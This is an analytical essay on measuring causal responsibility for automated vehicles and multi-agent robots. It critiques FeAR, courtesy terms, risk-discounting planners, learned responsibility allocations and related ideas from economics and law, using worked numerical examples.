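This is the but-for test with the simulated driver as the baseline. If the crash doesn't happen when the simulated driver replaces the responder, the responder could have prevented it by driving the same way. This doesn't show that a person could have prevented it if the simulated driver is software, which doesn't get tired or look at a phone. With a slower but attentive human as the baseline, the same crash could count as unavoidable for the responder. No reconstruction can confirm how the other road users would have behaved if the crash had gone differently.

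Official inquiries also have to judge what would have happened otherwise, without a record of it. Lagnado and colleagues describe an inquest into the death of a London barrister whom three police marksmen shot during a siege. The jury criticised the police for not considering whether his wife should speak to him, but decided that this had not contributed to his death. His family and friends thought it had. The post-mortem could establish that each of the three wounds would have been fatal alone, but no record could show what he would have done after talking to his wife. A measure that agreed with the jury would therefore have matched a considered guess.

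### Claims as a substitute for responsibility

Insurance claims are another possible check. A liability claim alleges that the insured side was legally responsible, whereas a count of all crashes includes those in which someone else hit a car that had done nothing unusual. Claims are therefore a better proxy for responsibility than crash counts, but only for legal responsibility, which already includes duty and fault. They also depend on whether anyone files a claim and whether the insurer settles a doubtful case to avoid the cost of disputing it. If FeAR values agreed with claims, the agreement might come mainly from the traffic rules in the baseline rather than from the safe moves that FeAR counts.

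Crash reports also tend to simplify causes. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers news reports from January 2015 to August 2025. The reports listed only one contributing factor for 79.7 per cent of the crashes involving vehicles with low-level automation and for 83.7 per cent of the others. By the but-for test, almost any collision between two moving vehicles has more than one cause, so these figures probably reflect where reporters stopped looking for causes.

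Distracted driving accounted for 28.7 per cent of contributing factors in the first group and 9.8 per cent in the second. Automation may make drivers less attentive, but the people writing the reports may also be quicker to look for inattention when a car was assisting the driver, and the reports don't show how much each explanation contributes. Dangerous or improper manoeuvres that the law did not prohibit accounted for another 20.2 per cent, against 15.7 per cent for other vehicles, and a fault code that lists only offences would omit them.

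### What never reaches the record

Near misses usually produce no claim or police report, so neither source can test a measure's values for them, but recorded traffic could. George and colleagues suggest using FeAR as an indicator of safety, and an analyst could calculate it from recordings and check whether high values come before hard braking, swerving or collisions. If they did, that would show that FeAR predicts danger, which is useful, but it would not show that 0.5 is the right share. There is also reason to expect false alarms, because a queue that moves off smoothly can produce large positive values.

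Crash records are least informative about people who force others to react without touching anyone. In one version of the intersection scene from the 2023 FeAR paper, the middle agent moves forward and hits the agent crossing in front. The agent rushing up behind has a FeAR of 0.7 towards the middle agent, compared with 0.6 for the crossing agent. Anyone who thinks the higher figure is a mistake would need to argue about the baseline or about which options count. A crash report would not provide that argument, because it would normally list the two agents that collided as the parties and might mention the one behind only as a witness.

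## Using responsibility to choose an action

An investigator calculates an action's responsibility after the event, but an automated car can do so beforehand for every action available to it. It would proceed as follows.

1. Predict what the other road users will do in the next time window.
2. Calculate how each available action would affect each of them.
3. Combine these effects into a single score for each action.
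4. Choose the action with the best score, leaving out any that would end in a collision.

In 2025, George and colleagues demonstrated this with FeAR in a constructed scene with eight agents.

### Eight agents near gridlock

Agents 3 to 6 are about to cross one another's paths. Agent 4 has to get out of agent 3's way, agent 5 out of agent 4's, agent 6 out of agent 5's, and agent 3 out of agent 6's. If any of them stays put, the agent coming from its right runs into it. If all four hold back out of caution, none of them gets through. Agents 1 and 2 move alongside agent 3 as if the three were a group. Agents 7 and 8 come towards agent 3, one behind the other, and slow down before they reach agent 4's path.

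The baseline actions come from a social force model. In this scene, nobody would collide if everyone followed them.

All four agents in the middle accelerate across another agent's path, so an observer might call them aggressive. But by their FeAR values, each is assertive towards the agent in front of it and courteous towards the agent on its right. Agent 4, for example, takes options from agent 5 but gives options to agent 3. George and colleagues credit the four agents' courtesy with helping to prevent gridlock.

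Whether an agent is assertive or courteous can depend as much on its position as on its movement. Agents 1 and 3 move almost identically, but agent 1 is assertive towards agent 7 and agent 3 is courteous towards it. Agent 7 slows down, which makes it assertive towards agent 8 behind it.

George and colleagues then treated agent 3's acceleration as undecided. They calculated its FeAR towards each of the seven other agents for every acceleration in a grid of magnitudes and directions. Most accelerations gave options to some agents and took options from others, so choosing one required a rule for combining the seven values.

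### Four ways to combine the scores

Agent 3 could minimise the mean value across agents, which lets gains for some offset losses for others. Minimising the maximum protects whoever loses most, while minimising the minimum gives the largest possible benefit to any one agent. Agent 3 could also choose the acceleration that restricts the fewest agents, regardless of how much it restricts each one. George and colleagues found that these rules can lead to very different accelerations.

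As an invented example, suppose a car's baseline action would end in a collision, and the car can choose between four other manoeuvres with the following FeAR values.

| Manoeuvre | Cyclist | Van driver | Pedestrian | Mean | Maximum | Minimum | People restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.10 | 0.2 | −0.7 | 2 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.9 | −0.03 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 2 |
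| S | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

The agent chooses P if it uses the mean, Q if it uses the maximum, R if it uses the minimum, and S if it uses the count. R halves the cyclist's options, but this doesn't affect the minimum, which depends only on the pedestrian's gain. S removes 40 per cent of the cyclist's options, but the count would be the same if the loss were 1 per cent.

If the baseline action had been safe, it would have scored 0 for everybody and beaten both Q and S. Under the maximum and the count, a car with a safe baseline action departs from it only for a manoeuvre that restricts nobody. Whoever sets the baseline therefore makes much of the decision under both rules.

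George and colleagues link the maximum to the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off members of society. But the highest FeAR value goes to the person who loses the largest share of her options, even if she still has plenty left. A pedestrian with only one safe move scores 0 if she would also have had only one under the baseline.

### What the search left out

Collision avoidance must be a separate constraint because an actor's FeAR towards another agent is the same whether the two crash or narrowly miss each other. A crash can improve the score, because the colliding agents stop and may leave more room for a third agent. George and colleagues therefore excluded the accelerations that would make agent 3 collide.

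They also assumed that agent 3 predicted the others' actions perfectly, and kept those predictions fixed while varying agent 3's acceleration, so agent 6 would do the same thing whether agent 3 made way for it or cut across its path. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) takes reactions into account. Its method predicts how another road user would behave without the automated vehicle, and uses the difference to estimate how strongly the two interact. The vehicle then uses this estimate in its decisions. However, a change in someone's behaviour doesn't show whether the vehicle has helped or hindered them.

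The search also gave agent 3 no reason to go anywhere, because its score counted only its effects on others. Adding its diagonal value, the share of its own options that it keeps, would not have helped, because that value depends only on what the others do. George and colleagues suggest adding FeAR to the objective that an existing planner minimises, alongside aims such as safety and efficiency. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* takes a similar approach in theory, with agents that weigh expected reward against the responsibility they may incur.

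### The cost to another driver

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, measure a car's effect on another driver by her costs instead of her options. Her costs rise when she has to change speed, drive less smoothly, come close to other cars or fall behind in reaching her goal. The car chooses the plan that minimises

own cost + λ × max(0, her cost − her cost in the alternative)

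where λ is the weight given to courtesy. Sun and colleagues call the second part inconvenience, not responsibility, but it is a causal measure, since it compares what the car does with an alternative. It is also one-sided, which they justify with prospect theory, the view that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. That is a reason to give gains less weight, but not to give them none.

The car is assumed to know the driver's costs and to expect her to respond in whatever way is best for her. The calculation therefore includes her reaction, unlike the one in the FeAR demonstration.

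In simulations, a more courteous car (one with a higher λ) left a larger gap when it merged in front of a human driver, so she braked less. When she was going slightly faster, it merged behind her instead. When it had to turn left across her path, it waited in the intersection until she had passed.

Sun and colleagues tried three alternatives: the car is absent, it does all it can to help the driver, or it carries on as before. The choice changed what the car did when the driver wanted to turn right and the car was coming from her left. With the third alternative, the car went first, because she would have had to slow down anyway and so going first added no inconvenience. With either of the others, it slowed down and let her turn.

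When responsibility is measured against the helpful alternative, the car chooses the same plan as it would by minimising its own cost plus λ times hers, a consequence that Sun and colleagues do not discuss. The car cannot leave her better off than its best possible help would, so the cut-off at zero never applies. Her cost in that alternative is also the same whichever plan the car is considering, so subtracting it doesn't affect the choice. Sun and colleagues had rejected the simpler formula because it penalises the car for costs it did not cause, which could make it too cautious.

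Sun and colleagues tested courtesy towards only one person at a time. In one simulation, a car had to use the oncoming lane to get past an obstacle. With a high enough λ, it first backed up to block the car behind it, so that a human driver coming the other way could pass undisturbed. The formula left out the blocked car's costs. They acknowledge that being courteous to everybody is difficult. The rules for combining FeAR values address this problem.

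They also used the courtesy term to explain how people drive. From 100 of 153 lane changes recorded on a Californian motorway, they inferred the cost function that best accounted for the drivers' behaviour, once with the courtesy term and once without. On the other 53, the version with the courtesy term planned paths closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind.

This is reasonable evidence that the term improves prediction, but weaker evidence about how much drivers care for one another. Adding courtesy cut the inferred weight on speed to about a hundredth of its previous value and raised one of the weights on comfort about a hundredfold, so the model may not have separated these motives well. Sun and colleagues warn that a car should not necessarily have the same priorities as human drivers.

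### A discount for people who caused the risk

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) score each possible path by the risk it creates for every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimate the harm from masses, speeds, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. They deliberately ignore age and gender.

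The planner rejects any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other path is available. It then chooses the path with the lowest combined cost for risk, progress and comfort. The cost for risk has four parts:

- the average risk across all road users;
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users;
- the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely;
- a discount for risk to people who are responsible for it.

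Responsibility here belongs to the people the car puts at risk, whereas FeAR assesses the car's own effect on them. It is also a moral judgement, not just a causal one. A road user's responsibility can rise if she breaks traffic rules, drives a heavy vehicle or has room to act differently. Geisslinger and colleagues want to discourage people from stepping in front of an automated car just because they know it will stop.

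Suppose a car has to pass a pedestrian who has stepped out illegally and a cyclist who is riding correctly. Passing on the left puts the pedestrian at a risk of 0.04 and the cyclist at 0.01. Passing on the right puts the pedestrian at 0.01 and the cyclist at 0.03. The average risk is 0.025 on the left and 0.02 on the right, so a car that minimises the average passes on the right. If the pedestrian's responsibility is 0.5, half of her risk no longer counts. The averages become 0.015 on the left and 0.0175 on the right, so the car passes on the left, closer to her.

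Geisslinger and colleagues say the discount never gives the car a reason to put a responsible person at greater risk for no benefit. This holds only if the discount is an average, like the risk it reduces. The formula in their preprint adds up the discounts without dividing by the number of road users. With four road users, a person with a responsibility of 0.5 would add a quarter of her risk to the cost through the average and subtract half of it through the discount, so endangering her would lower the sum of these two terms. The missing division is probably a notation error, because the text describes the discount as removing at most the person's own contribution.

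Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, the ethical planner exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less risk than the selfish one. The car's own risk was similar under both. However, the total harm to other people in the crashes that occurred was also similar. They attribute this mismatch between risk and harm to inaccuracies in their risk model and to the small number of crashes.

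The simulated road users did not react to the car, so the researchers left responsibility out of the test. The results therefore support giving weight to other people's risk, but they don't show what the discount would do, including whether it would make pedestrians more careful.

### Learning who gives way

Other researchers use "responsibility" to mean an agent's share of the work of keeping everyone safe, and they learn from recordings how people divide that work. They start from a control barrier function, a number that stays positive while the agents are safe. The planner limits how fast this number may fall, and the limit gets stricter as the number approaches zero.

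Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, base the number on how close two cars would come within a second if both kept their speed and heading. An even split requires each car to do half of what is needed to stay within the limit. A learned allocation raises or lowers each car's share. The adjustments must add up to zero or more, so one car can do less only if the other makes up at least the difference.

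It is impossible to tell from a recording alone whether a driver slowed down because she had to or because she wanted to. Cosner and colleagues therefore favour the most demanding allocation of responsibility that the recorded drivers still satisfied. Their model, trained on traffic in Boston, generally assigns more responsibility to the car behind than to the car in front. It also assigns a car stopped at an intersection more responsibility when another car is already crossing.

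They then used the allocation as a safety filter, which changes the car's intended action only as much as needed to satisfy the constraint. They simulated 120 ten-second scenarios, adding extra acceleration to the intended actions to give the filter something to correct. The table compares the learned allocation with an even split and with a filter that assumes the other driver will act in the worst possible way.

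| | Worst case | Even split | Learned allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 0.833% | 2.50% | 0.833% |
| Time spent off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance covered (score) | 290.21 | 309.21 | 307.84 |
| Violations of the constraint in recorded human driving | 43.99% | 8.13% | 9.51% |

The learned allocation was as safe as the worst-case filter and covered almost as much distance as the even split. But if the safety figures count scenarios, they are one, three and one out of 120, too few to rank the methods on safety. The last row is more informative because it shows that people often drive in ways a worst-case filter would forbid. They do so because they rely on one another to do their part.

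Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from its desired action. Suppose two robots are approaching each other and must reduce their closing speed by 1 m/s. In a simple version of the model, if the first has 80 per cent of the responsibility, it slows by 0.8 m/s and the second by 0.2 m/s.

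A driver who brakes to let somebody merge has a high responsibility under Remy and colleagues' definition, but probably a negative FeAR. A car programmed to minimise its responsibility would therefore drive considerately if responsibility were measured by FeAR, but would never give way under their definition.

Remy and colleagues first checked that their method could recover known allocations from artificial data. They then applied it to recordings of pairs of people swapping lanes in a driving simulator. When a faster car overtook a slower one, the model assigned more responsibility to the slower driver, because the slower drivers had made room. This accurately describes those drivers, but a car that adopted this allocation as a rule would always expect slower drivers to make way for it.

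The method worked poorly when both cars started side by side at the same speed. Sometimes one driver went first and sometimes the other, and the model learned an even split of responsibility in every situation. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) makes the allocations probabilistic, an extension Remy and colleagues had called for.

The results also depend on what each driver wanted to do, which the recordings don't show. Remy and colleagues wrote their own rules for what drivers want, for example that a driver who is ahead wants to speed up. If a driver who is ahead prefers a steady speed, the model will wrongly count this as giving way. The researchers have not yet used the allocations to control a robot.

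### Predicting who will be considerate

A planner can also use responsibility when it predicts what others will do. In *Interpretable Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles via Counterfactual Responsibility*, Hsu, Leung and colleagues (2023) define responsibility as how much an agent takes other agents' welfare into account, and estimate it by counterfactual reasoning. They sort the estimates into levels, which they build into an existing model that predicts trajectories. They report that the predictions were accurate and easier to interpret in a simulation study with recorded traffic. They did not test whether a car would choose better actions as a result.

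*Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* objects to equating responsibility with concern for others' welfare. Inferring such concern requires knowing drivers' aims and assuming that drivers pursue them more or less optimally. A driver who leaves a large gap may be thinking of the person behind her, or she may just not be in a hurry.

The reason a van driver leaves a gap may not matter much for prediction, as long as she leaves it again. How an autonomous car uses the prediction depends on its objective. A selfish car that predicts she will brake to let it in has a good reason to cut in front of her. With Sun and colleagues' courtesy term, the same prediction counts against cutting in, because the car would make her brake.

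## Is the action with the least responsibility socially optimal?

An action is socially optimal only if it gives the best result for everyone together, including the actor. A measure of effects on others leaves the actor out, so an automated car that always picked the action with the lowest responsibility would not necessarily serve everyone's interests. Yet George and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, call one of two manoeuvres "socially optimal" because it minimises an agent's causal responsibility towards the others.

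### Two crashes and the gap between them

The claim is about agent 2, which is already moving when agent 1 approaches from behind and agent 3 cuts across in front of it. The baseline for all three is to keep their speed and heading. George and colleagues describe three actions for agent 2.

| Agent 2's action | Result | FeAR towards agent 1 | FeAR towards agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Collides with agent 1 | Positive | Negative |
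| Accelerates gently | No collision | Negative | Positive |
| Accelerates hard | Collides with agent 3 | −0.1 | Positive, apparently below 0.1 |

They compare only slowing down with accelerating hard, and prefer the second because it gives options to agent 1 and takes few from agent 3. (The paper prints the last value as "0 > FeAR >> 0.1", which no number satisfies, but it also calls agent 2 "only lightly assertive" towards agent 3.)

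The paper describes agent 2 as crashing whichever of the two actions it takes. The comparison leaves out accelerating gently, which has the same pair of signs as accelerating hard but doesn't cause a crash. Read charitably, the paper claims only that one of the two actions restricts the other agents less. George and colleagues note that agent 2 affects agent 1 more than it affects agent 3, so favouring agent 1 makes sense if all that matters is how many options the others have left.

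Accelerating hard is far from socially optimal. Agent 2 runs into agent 3, but its FeAR towards agent 3 stays low because FeAR doesn't account for whether the two collide. It doesn't count the damage to agent 2 either. The two values for accelerating hard add up to slightly less than zero, while the baseline scores zero. An agent that minimised the signed sum would therefore choose to crash into agent 3 rather than follow its baseline, even if the baseline were perfectly safe.

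If agent 2 had to avoid collisions, as agent 3 does in the demonstration with eight agents, the gentle acceleration would be its only option, so the FeAR values would not affect its choice.

### Adding the actor's own cost

The claim does hold under certain conditions, which are easiest to see if we measure effects in costs instead of options. Let *a* be the action that the actor chooses and *b* its baseline action. The signed responsibility for *a* is the cost to the others under *a* minus their cost under *b*:

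R(*a*) = others' cost under *a* − others' cost under *b*

Everybody's total cost under *a* is the actor's own cost plus the others' cost. Substituting gives

own cost under *a* + R(*a*) = total cost under *a* − others' cost under *b*

The last term is the same whichever action the actor chooses, so the action that minimises the actor's own cost plus signed responsibility also minimises the total. If social welfare is the sum of everyone's welfare, that action is socially optimal given what the others do. Minimising R(*a*) alone leaves out the actor's own cost, so it gives the socially optimal action only if including that cost would not change the choice.

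Suppose a driver can yield at a junction, which delays her by 10 seconds and saves another driver 2 seconds. On another day, she can take a detour that delays her by 3 seconds and saves someone else 8. Her baseline is to do neither, which scores 0 in every row below, so a negative score means that she should yield or take the detour.

| Change from the baseline, in seconds | Yielding | Detour |
|---|---|---|
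| Total cost | +8 | −5 |
| Signed responsibility alone | −2 | −8 |
| Own cost + signed responsibility | +8 | −5 |
| Own cost + one-sided responsibility | +10 | +3 |
| Own cost + magnitude | +12 | +11 |

If she minimises signed responsibility alone, she yields and wastes 8 seconds overall. She also correctly takes the detour, but would have taken it even if it had delayed her by an hour. If she adds her own lost time to a one-sided or magnitude measure, she correctly refuses to yield but also refuses the detour. She gets no credit for the 8 seconds under a one-sided measure, and they count against her under a magnitude measure.

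With a signed measure, the choice of baseline no longer affects the decision, because it changes R(*a*) by the same amount for every action. Parties who disagree about what the driver owed the others can still agree on the best action. With a one-sided measure, the baseline can change the decision. If the detour is the baseline, staying on the direct route delays the other driver by 8 seconds, which is more than the 3 seconds lost by taking the detour, so the driver takes the detour.

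The helpful alternative in Sun and colleagues' work on courteous cars is a baseline of this kind. When the courtesy weight λ is 1, a car that uses this baseline minimises the two drivers' total cost.

Values of λ other than 1 can lead to the wrong choice even with a signed measure. With λ = 0.3, the detour scores 3 − 2.4, or +0.6, and the driver refuses it. With λ = 6, yielding scores 10 − 12, or −2, and she gives up 10 seconds to save somebody 2. Sun and colleagues suggest that designers might give cars a higher λ than human drivers have, particularly when the cars carry no passengers. It makes sense for an empty car to be more accommodating, but a designer who wants to minimise total cost can account for this by lowering the cost assigned to the car's own delay and leaving λ at 1.

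### Tolls and difference rewards

Economists reached the same formula by looking for a way to make self-interested choices socially optimal. In 1920, Arthur Pigou proposed taxing activities that harm others and paying bounties for those that benefit them. A congestion toll is one such tax. A driver who joins a busy road already bears her own delay, so the toll has to cover only the delay she causes everyone else. Once she pays it, minimising her own costs also minimises the total. A one-sided measure counts harms but not benefits, like Pigou's scheme without the bounties.

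Computer scientists use a similar idea to train large groups of learning agents. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed what researchers now call difference rewards. An agent's reward is

D = G(what happened) − G(what would have happened with the agent's default action)

where G is a score for how well the whole system performs, including the agent itself. They called one version the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Since the agent's choice doesn't affect the second term, any action that raises D raises G by the same amount. If G is minus the total time that everybody loses, D is −8 for yielding and +5 for taking the detour.

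Giving every agent G itself would create the same incentive, but the agents would learn more slowly. In a fleet of a thousand cars, a saving of 5 seconds by one car is hard to detect among the changes that the other 999 cause. Subtracting the second term removes much of this noise.

A difference reward is signed responsibility with the sign reversed, minus the change in the agent's own cost. So one version of the claim about responsibility is correct and standard practice, but in that version the agent counts its own cost as well as its effects on others.

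The baseline still matters if the agent can choose whether to take part. Suppose a city pays drivers for every second they save others, compared with a baseline of cutting in. Somebody with nowhere to go could then earn money by driving around and not cutting in. To prevent this, the city would have to count staying at home as one of that person's actions and measure it against the same baseline as driving.

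### Stuck in a poor arrangement

All of this takes the other agents' actions as given. When every agent minimises total cost on that basis, the result can still be poor. Suppose two warehouse robots coming from opposite ends have to pass each other. If both keep to the west side, each takes 20 seconds. If both keep to the east side, which has more room, each takes 12 seconds. If one keeps west and the other east, they meet head-on and each takes 30 seconds.

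Once both robots are on the west side, their total is 40 seconds. They could lower it to 24 by switching together, but either robot would raise it to 60 by switching alone, so neither switches. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no agent can do better by changing only its own action. The best arrangement is also an equilibrium, so the robots would stay there if they reached it. Letting them improve one at a time doesn't guarantee that they will, because they stop when no single change can lower the total, and that may happen at 40.

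Ronald Coase made a related argument against Pigou's taxes in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In his example, a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year to its neighbours, and a device that prevents the smoke costs $90. With a tax of $100, the owner installs the device. But if the neighbours could avoid the damage by moving away for $40, it would be better for them to move and for the factory to go on smoking. The tax gives the owner the right incentive only if we assume the neighbours stay, and once the device is installed, they have no reason to leave.

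Coase argued that it is a mistake to ask only how to restrain whoever does the harm, because harm is reciprocal and protecting a factory's neighbours harms the factory. Agents that share a space constantly restrict each other in this way. When a delivery robot squeezes past two people chatting in a corridor, it restricts their movement, but they were already in its way. If the robot turns back to spare them, it may lose a minute and a half, even though either person could have let it through by taking half a step. A planner that treats their positions as fixed won't find that solution, however well it weighs the robot's delay against the inconvenience to them.

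Coase also argued that people who could bargain at no cost would settle on the efficient arrangement whoever had the legal right. A factory and its neighbours may sometimes be able to bargain like this, but two drivers who reach a junction at the same moment can hardly negotiate, so the outcome depends much more on which of them the rules favour.

### When both sides can take care

Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) examines how liability rules affect how much care people take. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm however careful she was. This gives her a financial reason to be careful, but a victim who expects full compensation has none. Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if she took less than due care, so she takes due care. The victim then bears his own losses, so he takes care as well.

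A system that puts all the responsibility on one agent can have the same effect as strict liability. Dividing the responsibility doesn't necessarily help. Suppose one driver is following another, their expected crash cost is 30 units, and each can take a precaution that costs 6 units and lowers the crash cost by 10. The total cost is lowest, at 22 units, if both take the precaution. But if they split the crash cost equally, each saves only 5 units by spending 6, so neither does.

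Both agents would take the precaution only if each had to pay the full 10 units for omitting it. A difference reward charges them in this way, and unlike Shapley shares, the payments can add up to more than the damage. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that, under fairly general conditions, no rule that divides exactly what a team produces among its members can give them all the right incentives. An analyst may therefore need a different measure for settling a damage claim than for guiding a car's actions.

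Shavell also considered how much people drive, not only how carefully. Under a negligence rule, careful drivers don't pay for the accidents that happen despite their care, so they drive too much. FeAR has a similar gap, because an agent that follows its baseline action scores zero towards everyone, however much its presence crowds a street.

### Options are not welfare

FeAR counts options, but the formula for total cost needs the actor's cost and the effects on others in the same unit. FeAR doesn't determine how many seconds of delay to the actor are worth 20 per cent of a cyclist's safe moves. Anyone who adds FeAR to a planner's other costs, as George and colleagues suggest, has to choose a rate for converting between them.

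Even without the actor's cost, a sum of FeAR values corresponds to a rather particular idea of what is good for people. Let *n* be the number of other agents. Before clipping,

sum of FeAR values = *n* − sum of (actual count / baseline count)

An agent that minimises the signed sum therefore maximises a weighted total of other people's safe moves, where each person's weight is 1 divided by the number of safe moves she has under the baseline. If a pedestrian has four safe moves under the baseline and a van driver has twelve, one more move for the pedestrian counts as much as three more for the driver. Giving more weight to people with few options may be fair, but the weights come from how George and colleagues normalise the measure, not from how much anyone needs those moves.

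The moves also differ in value. A driver waiting at a red light gains nothing from extra room ahead of her. An ambulance crew that loses the only clear lane loses nearly everything that matters to them, even if they can still stop, reverse or pull onto the verge.

Economists have had the same argument about measuring freedom. In 1990, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proved that anyone who accepts three simple axioms must rank sets of options by how many options they contain. One of the axioms holds that any two sets with a single option each offer the same freedom of choice. Amartya Sen objected that the value of freedom depends partly on how good the options are. For traffic, Sen's objection seems decisive whenever the aim is welfare, since a driver whose only option is to brake hard is worse off than one whose only option is to wait a second.

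### Too much yielding

If every agent minimises only its effects on others, traffic may stop. When two people reach a narrow doorway together, each can reduce the other's delay by waiting, so both wait. It helps if each person also counts their own delay. If one of them sees that the other has stopped, she should go through, because this saves her time and delays nobody further.

Robots in crowds can get stuck even when they are programmed to make progress. In 2010, the roboticists Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot's planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stands still or makes pointless evasive movements. They argued that predicting each person's path more accurately would not solve the problem. In a dense enough crowd, no gap is wide enough if everyone keeps to the predicted path, but people get through because they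 make room for one another. Trautman and Krause therefore had their planner predict the movements of the robot and the people jointly, which the FeAR demonstration with eight agents does not do.

A car that accounts for how people will react to it can become too aggressive. According to Sun and colleagues, planners that only predicted and avoided people were too conservative, but once planners accounted for their own influence, cars started to cut people off and inch forward at intersections to go first. Sun and colleagues introduced the courtesy term to correct this.

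A car that reliably yields can also be exploited. Suppose a pedestrian saves 4 seconds by stepping out in front of a car, which loses 10 seconds by stopping. Once she is on the road, stopping is the best thing the car can do for everybody. But if she knows in advance that the car will therefore stop, she can safely step out every time. Together they lose a net 6 seconds each time, even though the car's decision is optimal given what she has done.

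The planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball analysed this situation in 2018 as a game of chicken. A pedestrian who steps out today takes a risk, because the driver may be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. If an automated car always stops, most of that risk disappears. Millard-Ball concluded that automated cars could be slow in cities, which might limit their appeal, but that neighbourhoods could become better places to walk. Whether this is exploitation or progress depends partly on effects not counted in the 4 and 10 seconds, such as quieter streets. If it is a problem, the remedy probably has to come from priority rules that pedestrians believe in, because a single car cannot solve it by calculating its next move more carefully.

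### Responsibility as a limit

Low responsibility is easier to defend as a limit than as the goal. An action that is best in total can still place a heavy burden on one person. If a manoeuvre saves eight drivers 2 seconds each and delays a cyclist by 15, the total delay falls by 1 second, but the cyclist could reasonably complain, especially if this happens to her every morning. A designer could rule out any manoeuvre that delays somebody by more than, say, 5 seconds relative to the baseline, and let the car minimise total delay among the rest. In this example, the limit would add a second to the total delay in exchange for a protection that many people would want.

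With a limit of zero, the car may never leave anyone else worse off than the baseline would. If the car is no worse off either, then someone is better off or everyone is equally well off, and the designer can defend the choice without deciding whether a second of a cyclist's time is worth as much as a second of a driver's. The baseline then matters a great deal, because it determines the minimum each person can insist on.

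Work on how drivers share the task of staying safe, such as *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, also ties responsibility to a limit, here a safety constraint. This approach gives no reason to minimise anyone's responsibility, since someone has to adjust their behaviour to meet the constraint.

Counting options is also more defensible when the actor knows little about what others want. Suppose a pedestrian would have ten safe moves under the baseline and wants one of them, but a robot does not know which. If the robot blocks three moves and frees none, the probability that it blocks the one she wants is 0.3, which is also its FeAR. It is sensible for a robot in a station concourse full of strangers to keep that number low. The argument weakens once the robot learns something about her, for example that she is walking towards a particular door.

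A limit on responsibility protects people only if the definition of responsibility covers the harm. *Higher-Order Responsibility* describes two factories that each have 20 kilograms of a pollutant, enough for either one to violate an environmental limit by itself. Under the strict test that Jiang and Naumov use, neither factory is responsible for a violation, because neither could have prevented it if the other had dumped its pollutant. This is true even if only one factory pollutes, so a rule that forbids only this kind of responsibility would permit the pollution.

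### Planning for what the others might do

*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) uses a definition that avoids this result. An agent is passively responsible for an outcome if it could have prevented the outcome while everyone else acted as they did. Before acting, the agent anticipates this responsibility if its plan would make it responsible in at least one situation it considers possible, whatever it expects the others to do.

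Under this definition, each factory anticipates responsibility for polluting, because the other might keep its load. The same reasoning applies to overdetermined outcomes. In an example from the paper, three men push a car off a cliff, although two would have been enough. Afterwards none of them is passively responsible, since the car would have gone over without any one of them. But while deciding, each man has to consider that only one of the others might push, in which case he could save the car by not pushing. If all three avoid anticipated responsibility, nobody pushes.

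Parker and colleagues prove that this works in general. If every agent follows a plan under which it doesn't anticipate passive responsibility for missing a goal, the agents reach the goal, unless the goal was impossible from the start. The agents don't need to communicate, and none of them has to be able to guarantee success alone.

For instance, suppose two robots each stand beside a table and cannot move from their places, and the goal is to have both tables lifted. A robot that does nothing may be responsible for a failure to reach the goal, because the other robot may lift its table. Lifting its own table rules this out, because if the goal still fails, the robot could not have done anything more. If each robot chooses the action with the least responsibility, both therefore lift their tables and reach the goal.

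The theorem does not guarantee that such plans exist. In the paper's main example, two automated vehicles approach a junction, and each can move or wait at each of two steps. If the only goal is to avoid a collision, a vehicle can avoid responsibility by waiting at both steps, but if both vehicles do this, neither gets across. Parker and colleagues note that a vehicle that waits at both steps is actively responsible for never crossing, meaning that its own actions guaranteed this outcome.

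If the goal is for both vehicles to cross safely, every plan carries some anticipated responsibility, because whether a vehicle goes first or waits, the other may do the same. The theorem then offers no guidance. Like the two people at the doorway, the vehicles would need a convention about who goes first, or some idea of what the other is likely to do. The model has no probabilities and treats every plan of the other agents as possible, which Parker and colleagues list as something to improve. They outline how existing planning software could apply their definitions but leave a full implementation and practical tests to future work.

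De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2025) connect several kinds of responsibility with established ways of choosing a strategy. A winning strategy reaches the goal whatever the others do, and a dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative in every case. A strategy is best-effort if no alternative does better in some cases and equally well in the rest. The connection yields algorithms for anticipating and attributing responsibility.

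*Responsibility-aware Strategic Reasoning in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu, Najib and Oren, 2025) shows how to compute joint strategies that bring about a required outcome while balancing each agent's expected reward against its share of causal responsibility. These strategies are stable because they are Nash equilibria, but a stable arrangement may be a poor one, as in the warehouse robot example.

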